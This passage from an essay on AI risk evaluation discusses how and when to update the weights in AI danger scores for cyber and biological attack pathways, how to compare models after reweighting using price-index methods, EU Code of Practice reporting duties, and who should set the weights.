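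Noise is another cost. If each expert estimate has a typical error of 5 percentage points, two successive estimates will differ by more than 7 points about a third of the time even when the true value has stayed the same. Blending the old estimate with the new one helps. If σ is the typical error of each estimate and δ is the typical drift between them, the best share to give the new estimate is:

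(σ² + δ²) ÷ (2σ² + δ²)

This is half when there is no drift, two thirds when drift is as large as the error, and 91 percent when drift is three times as large. The formula assumes independent errors, so it won't remove a bias that the same experts have both times.

Some defenses can also disappear before the next review. In the two-route example, the defense on A1 (exploiting the software flaw) lowers the weight on A2 (taking control of the server) from 0.45 to 0.045. If there is a 10 percent chance that the defense is not in place at any given time before the next review, the expected weight on A2 is about 0.086, nearly twice the weight with the defense in place. Leaving the weight at 0.45 until the defense has proved reliable would understate B2 (giving a stolen account administrator rights). Because relative weights add up to one, B2's share would be 29 percent instead of 45, just when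 that skill has become more important.

Whether a new estimate is worth making depends on who will use it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives an illustrative figure of $67.9 billion a year for the cyber harm that a model at the level of Mythos Preview would add, assuming that defenders gain nothing from AI. About 73 percent of that harm comes from common attacks such as phishing. If defensive AI prevented three quarters of that part, the total would fall to $30.7 billion, still far above the paper's $1 billion reference point. Someone deciding whether to allow public access could therefore manage without a better estimate of defensive AI, but someone setting relative weights would need one, because the share from common attacks would fall from 73 to 40 percent.

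### Triggers from the two-route example

A trigger is a measurable change that prompts an update before the next scheduled review. The two-route example shows how to derive one. Let a be the probability of completing A1, and keep the other steps at their original values. When attackers try both routes in every attempt, the marginal weights are:

- A1: 0.36
- A2: 0.9a
- B1 (tricking an employee): 0.2 − 0.08a
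- B2: 0.5 − 0.2a

At the starting value of 0.5, A2 has the largest weight, followed by B2, A1 and B1. Setting the formula for A2 equal to each of the others gives the points where the order changes.

| When A1 falls below | Change in the order |
|---|---|
| 0.45 | B2 overtakes A2 and takes first place |
| 0.40 | A1 overtakes A2 |
| 0.20 | B1 overtakes A2, leaving A2 last |

A rise in A1 can also trigger re-estimation. If better exploits or slower patching raised A1 above 0.70, its weight would exceed the weight on B2. If attackers had to choose a single route, the threshold would instead be 0.25, where route B becomes the better choice.

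An analyst can convert these values into the share of servers still unpatched, which is easier to measure. If the exploit works half the time on an unpatched server, the three points in the table correspond to 91, 80 and 41 percent unpatched. In the Qualys data, the share was 88 percent at CISA's listing and 35 percent four weeks later. If it fell in a straight line between those points, A2 would already have lost first place on the day of the listing. A1 would overtake A2 about 4 days after the listing, and B1 would overtake A2 about 25 days after it.

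No expert panel could re-estimate the weight for a single known flaw as fast as patching changes it, but the analyst can calculate the whole sequence of weights in advance from the patching data. Most evaluators instead weight the skill of exploiting known flaws in general. Average exposure to those flaws changes much more slowly, because new ones appear as companies patch old ones, so a review every few months is enough.

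A change in the order is a good reason to recalculate, but not to call the experts back. When A1 is at 0.45, the weights on A2 and B2 are both about 0.41, so putting them in the wrong order matters little. The measurement may also be too uncertain to show that anything has changed. If 43 of 50 sampled servers are unpatched, the true share could be from about 74 to 93 percent, a range that includes the 91 percent trigger. If 430 of 500 are unpatched, the range is 83 to 89 percent, which is entirely below the trigger, so the analyst can act.

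*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* guards against noise in a similar way. It proposes extra safeguards once an AI model can complete a simulated network attack from start to finish, but only if the lower confidence bound on its success rate is above zero. Evaluators must fix the number of trials and the computing budget in advance. The number of trials matters because two successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent.

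SaferAI does not estimate AI uplift for steps that attackers complete more than 85 percent of the time without AI. Such a step stays in the risk model at a fixed value, and any capability that helps only with that step gets no weight. The analyst should therefore also ask experts for an uplift estimate as soon as a new defense pushes a step's success rate without AI below 85 percent.

In biology, this rule tells evaluators when to re-estimate the weight on evading DNA screening. Suppose providers that screen stop 90 percent of dangerous orders. An attacker who can place one order with a random provider has a less than 85 percent chance of getting the DNA once about 17 percent of providers screen. If the attacker can place three orders, the chance falls below 85 percent once about 59 percent of providers screen. An evaluator who never checks the share of providers that screen could leave the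 weight on evasion at zero long after evasion starts to matter.

### A review procedure

The evidence favors keeping the risk model's structure fixed for about a year while updating its measured inputs much more often.

1. Fix the pathways, the steps, the definition of a weight and the benchmarks. Change them between annual reviews only if a new route appears or a benchmark stops working. The best AI models solved about 55 percent of Cybench in October 2025, but by July 2026 *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* had rejected it as an indicator because the top score was around 93 percent.

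2. Give every parameter its own date, source and range. A weight that combines patching data from this month with expert estimates from last year should show both dates.

3. Set each review interval by dividing the error you can tolerate by the expected drift. The share of flaws still open after four weeks rose by 8 percentage points in a year. If an error of 2 points is acceptable, that figure needs a review every three months.

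4. Write down the triggers in advance, with the number that sets off each one and the person who checks it.

5. When a trigger occurs, recalculate with the existing estimates first. Go back to the experts only for values that nobody has estimated or that new evidence contradicts.

6. Record whether each change came from drift, learning or a new method, and keep the old versions available. Empirical Security's *EPSS Models* describes a service that offers scores from versions 3, 4 and 5 side by side, each with the time of its calculation.

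The table gives a possible schedule. The intervals are judgments based on how fast each input has changed so far.

| Input | Scheduled review | Trigger for an earlier update |
|---|---|---|
| Share of computers still unpatched | Every three months | A step reaches a value where the weights change order |
| Access factor for an AI model | Every three months and at each release | Someone finds a bypass, the developer changes a filter, or an open-weight model catches up |
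| Share of DNA providers that screen | Every six months | The share passes the level at which evasion starts to matter |
| Expert estimates of uplift | Once a year | A step falls below 85 percent, a benchmark stops working, or a trial contradicts the estimate |
| Probability of a rare catastrophe | Once a year | New evidence about a step, but never a quiet period alone |

### What the EU requires

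The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way of complying with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code requires companies that sign and make the most advanced AI models to give the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why the risks from a model are acceptable. They must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation, such as a change in the model's capabilities or use, a serious incident involving a similar model, or developments suggesting that the risk assessment is materially inaccurate.

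A company that deliberately changes a model must finish updating its report before it releases the change. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months. Each update needs a version number, a date and an account of what changed and why. The company's wider safety framework needs an assessment at least once a year, or sooner if, for example, a safeguard has become much less effective.

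The six-month duty to update doesn't apply if the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting have stayed the same since the last report. So a company doesn't have to update on schedule merely because patching has slowed or DNA screening has improved. A change in outside defenses requires an update only if it is serious enough to undermine the company's explanation, and the company is the first to judge whether it is.

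The chapter also doesn't require numerical weights, and a company may describe a risk as "moderate". But every Model Report must state the foreseeable conditions under which its explanation would no longer hold, and the company must update the report once one of them occurs, even if the model is unchanged. A company could list its triggers there, such as an open-weight model matching its own on a named test or the access factor rising above 0.2. A condition like "a significant change in the threat landscape" might also meet the requirement, but it would leave the company to decide whether the change had happened.

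## Comparing AI models after the weights have changed

A new AI model's danger score may differ from its predecessor's because the model's capabilities changed or because the risk weights did. Suppose an evaluator uses the relative weights from the two-route example. An older model scores 0.4 on all four capabilities. A newer one is much better at taking control of a server (A2), slightly better at exploiting the flaw (A1) and worse at giving a stolen account administrator rights (B2).

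| Capability | Weight before the defense | Weight after the defense | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (defended) | 26.3% | 33.0% | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| A2 | 32.8% | 4.1% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| B1 | 11.7% | 18.0% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B2 | 29.2% | 44.9% | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Under the old weights, the newer model scores 0.528 and the older one 0.400. Under the new weights, they score 0.405 and 0.400. The newer model is twice as good at A2, but the defense has made that skill nearly useless. If the evaluator published each model's score with the weights of its time, readers would see a rise from 0.400 to 0.405 and might conclude that AI had hardly changed.

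### Old basket or new basket

Statistical agencies face the same problem when they measure inflation, because prices and shopping habits change together. *Challenges in Consumer Price Index Construction* (Diewert and Shimizu, 2025) describes two basic solutions. A Laspeyres index compares the cost of the old basket of goods in both periods, and a Paasche index does the same with the new basket. For danger scores, capability scores replace prices, and risk weights replace the quantities in the basket. The newer model is then 32 percent more dangerous with the old weights (Laspeyres) and 1 percent more dangerous with the new weights (Paasche).

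Diewert and Shimizu consider the two methods equally plausible. If an agency needs a single number, they favor the Fisher index, which is the square root of the product of the two indexes. Here it gives 16 percent.

That compromise makes less sense for danger scores, because the 16 percent figure describes neither the situation with the defense nor the one without it. A regulator deciding whether to allow the newer model today needs the current weights, since attackers face the current defenses. The old weights show how the models would compare if the defense failed, or in places that never installed it.

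### Splitting the change

An evaluator may still want to know how much of the change from 0.400 to 0.405 came from the AI and how much from the weights. The answer depends on which the evaluator switches first. Switching to the newer model first adds 0.128, and then switching to the new weights subtracts 0.124. (The parts differ slightly from the total because of rounding.) If the evaluator switches the weights first, the weight effect is zero, because the older model scores 0.400 under any weights, and the capability effect is only 0.005.

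*Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) explains that the two orders differ in where they count the joint effect of both changes. In this example, the whole 0.124 is a joint effect. The new weights lower the score only because the newer model improved most in the skill that lost its value.

*A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) recommends the Shapley value, which here averages each effect over the two orders. This gives a capability effect of +0.067 and a weight effect of −0.062.

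An average can also hide results with opposite signs. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) divided the difference in death rates between men and women in intensive care into two parts, patients' condition on arrival and everything else. They did this for 139 subsets of the data, using first one sex and then the other as the starting point. With the simplest statistical model, switching the starting point changed the sign of at least one part in 27 subsets, although only two reversals were statistically significant. They advise always reporting the results from both starting points.

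The same reversal can happen with danger scores. The table uses plain marginal weights. If the defense is a patch that nine companies in ten have installed, the weight on A1 should instead fall to a tenth, from 0.36 to 0.036, before the evaluator converts the weights to shares. The newer model then scores 0.364, below the older model's 0.400. The capability effect is +0.128 under the old weights and −0.036 under the new ones. Their average, +0.046, would make the newer model look somewhat more dangerous, although it is now less useful to attackers.

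### Why chained scores drift

An evaluator who updates the weights every few months might compare each model only with the one before it and multiply the results, which statisticians call chaining. This keeps every comparison up to date, but the overall result can become less accurate when weights swing back and forth.

Diewert (2021), in *Scanner Data, Elementary Price Indexes and the Chain Drift Problem*, gives an example of how badly chained indexes can drift. A shop halves the price of a product and sales jump from 10 units to 5,000. When the price goes back up, customers have stocked up and buy only one unit. Prices end where they began, yet the chained Laspeyres index finishes 87 percent too high and the chained Paasche index 49 percent too low. Even the chained Fisher index is 2 percent too low.

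Danger scores could drift in the same way. Suppose the defense takes effect after the newer model comes out and fails later. A third model then replaces the newer one and scores 0.4 on everything, perhaps because its developer removed material on hacking from its training. The scores and defenses are now the same as at the start. But a chained Laspeyres index rises by 32 percent at the first step, which uses the old weights, and falls by only 1 percent at the second, which uses the weights from when the defense was working, so it ends 31 percent too high. After three such cycles it would have more than doubled. A chained Paasche index would end 23 percent too low after one cycle.

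The simplest remedy is to score every model under the same weights. Diewert notes that a fixed basket of goods becomes harder to price as products disappear from shops, but an evaluator who has kept the capability scores can apply any set of weights to them at any time, provided the tasks stay the same. Comparisons under a single set of weights are also consistent. If the second model is 10 percent more dangerous than the first, and the third is 10 percent more dangerous than the second, then the third is 21 percent more dangerous than the first. Diewert and Shimizu point out that Laspeyres, Paasche and Fisher indexes do not guarantee this consistency when the weights change between comparisons.

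Statistical agencies often join an old series to a new one. The IMF's *Updating CPI Weights and Linking New to Previous CPI Series* recommends that they calculate both for an overlap period, preferably a year, and then rescale one so that the two meet. It also recommends warning users that the two series are not strictly comparable.

Using both sets of weights for a while is a good idea for danger scores too, but no single factor would convert new scores into old ones. The evaluator would have to multiply the older model's score by 1 and the newer model's by 1.31.

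### What the danger score leaves out

Because the weights are relative, the older model's danger score stays at 0.400 even though the defense cuts the attackers' overall success rate from 0.28 to 0.118. Price indexes have the same limitation by design. If a defense cut every weight by 90 percent, neither the Laspeyres nor the Paasche comparison would change.

The evaluator should therefore run the full risk model for each AI model and publish the result next to the score. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose an attacker's chance of completing each step equals the AI model's score on that step, and the defense cuts the chance at A1 to a tenth.

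| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Danger score, weights from before the defense | 0.400 | 0.528 |
| Danger score, weights from after the defense | 0.400 | 0.405 |
| Attack succeeds, before the defense | 29.4% | 47.2% |
| Attack succeeds, after the defense | 17.3% | 15.5% |

The full calculation shows that both models have become much less dangerous, and it reverses their order. The newer model has a slightly higher danger score after the defense, but attackers who use it succeed less often. This is because the defense in this calculation works like the patch described above, so a better score on A1 counts for much less than its plain marginal weight suggests.

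Using the weights without converting them to shares would help only partly. The newer model's weighted total would fall 39 percent, from 0.724 to 0.441, while the success rate of attackers who use it falls by two thirds. When two models have nearly equal danger scores, the evaluator should rank them by the full calculation.

### What to publish

The raw score for each capability matters most, because anyone who has it can apply different weights. Scores for individual tasks are even more useful, because an evaluator may later decide to split a capability in two.

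Re-testing older models can be hard, as the testing organization METR found. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks but re-estimated only 14 of 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the testing software, and some had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend.

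The new tasks changed the estimates of AI progress even though the models were the same. The time horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 35 percent, and that of GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. As a result, GPT-5's horizon went from about 26 times as long as GPT-4's to about 61 times as long. Comparing the old figure for GPT-4 with the new one for GPT-5 would give a ratio of about 40, which neither set of tasks supports. Most of the new estimates were within the old margins of error, so the revision doesn't show that the first version was badly wrong. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* offers both versions, labeled by version number.

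Changing the weights is easier to handle than changing the tasks, because it requires only arithmetic. Each version of the weights should have a date and list its assumptions about defenses, such as the share of servers still unpatched. When a new version comes out, the evaluator should re-score all earlier models under it and keep the old results available, as the publishers of exploit prediction scores do. Corrections to an old version should go into a separately labeled edition of it.

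Three sets of results would cover most needs: one with the current weights, one with the previous weights, and one that assumes the most important defense has failed. The first is for decisions about releasing a model, and the second lets readers separate AI progress from changes in the weights. The third shows the risk if that defense fails. In the example, the newer model would then be the more dangerous one. Reports can also include sets with and without model safeguards, but there should be no more than a handful in all.

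The evaluator should also keep testing capabilities whose weight has fallen almost to zero. A2 has only 4.1 percent of the weight after the defense, but without its tasks the newer model would score 0.388 and appear safer than the older one under the plain marginal weights. If the defense later failed, A2 would regain 32.8 percent of the weight, and the evaluator would have no score for it. METR's experience suggests running these tasks when a model comes out, since the model may not be available later. The evaluator could reduce the cost by using a smaller sample of tasks, as long as it is large enough to distinguish a score of 0.4 from one of 0.8.

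### Who should set the weights

A developer would gain from a revision of the weights that lowered its newer model's score from 0.528 to 0.405, particularly if a regulator had set a limit of 0.5. The revision might be entirely correct. But a shared limit of the kind that *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* looks for would mean little for danger scores if each company chose its own weights.

The World Bank's Doing Business index, which ranked countries by how easy they made it to run a company, shows how revisions to a method can cause trouble even without cheating. Chile's position rose and fell as the Bank changed its method. In January 2018, the Bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, recalculated the rankings using only the measures available throughout a five-year period. In *Doing Business*, Romer found that Chile fell by 5 places, compared with a fall of 21 to 23 places in the published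 rankings. He had decided in advance which measures to include. He also warned that other fixed sets would give different rankings, so holding the method constant still requires choosing one.

*On the Integrity of the “Ease of Doing Business” Indicators* (Morck and Shou, 2018) reports an outside audit of the World Bank's data for Chile and twelve other economies. The two auditors found no manipulation in the three editions they checked, and a sound economic reason for every major change of method. But the changes moved countries' scores for reasons unrelated to business conditions. The Bank had usually recalculated only one earlier year with each new method, which the auditors called inadequate.

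Sandefur and Wadhwa, in *Why the World Bank Should Ditch the "Doing Business" Rankings*, argue that researchers should commit to a method before they see the results. They doubt that the Bank would have left its method alone if an innocent change had put Chile first. They acknowledge that the discrepancies were much smaller for most countries. According to a follow-up from the Center for Global Development, which published their analysis, a World Bank official replied that the changes were deliberate improvements.

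Both sides could be right, because revisions that are each justified can still bias the result. Suppose four corrections to the weights are available, and each is equally likely to raise or lower a model's danger score by 0.03. Making all four would leave the score unchanged on average. If the developer proposed only the corrections that lower the score, it would fall by 0.06 on average, and a reviewer who checked each proposal separately would find nothing wrong.

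Rules set in advance can prevent much of this. The evaluator can publish the formula, the data sources and the triggers for an update before testing a model, and then apply every update the rules require, whichever way it moves the score. Morck and Shou suggest that the World Bank change its method only to fix confirmed problems, perhaps after a peer-reviewed article and an independent check. Such a review would be too slow for a patching rate that changes within months, but it suits changes to the definition of a weight or the set of tasks. Morck and Shou also suggest adding new indicators instead of altering old ones, and publishing a separate stable series.

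No rule can anticipate every change, so someone has to judge the changes the rules don't cover. Ideally, an outside body would set the shared weights, and developers would supply evidence and have the right to object publicly. Developers know their own models well, but they have no special knowledge of how many companies have installed a patch or how many DNA providers screen their orders. An outside body can have biases too, especially if developers fund it, so others need to be able to check its calculations.

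Reviewers can check a revision only if they can see where the numbers came from. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes one company's framework for scoring properties such as how long a harm lasts and how easy it is to detect without explaining how it reaches the scores. It recommends that the company publish the step-by-step risk models behind them. Full publication could help attackers, for example by naming DNA providers that don't screen orders, so the evaluator can publish the totals and show the details to reviewers in confidence.

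Reviewers also can't catch problems in versions they don't examine. The audit of Doing Business checked the 2015, 2016 and 2017 editions. In 2021, the World Bank ended the index after the law firm WilmerHale concluded that pressure from the Bank's leadership had led staff to change China's data in the 2018 edition. Reviewers should therefore check every new version of the risk weights before it affects a decision, unless a defense suddenly fails. In that case, the higher weights should take effect at once and the review can follow. A revision that lowers a model's score can wait for review, since waiting usually just delays a release.
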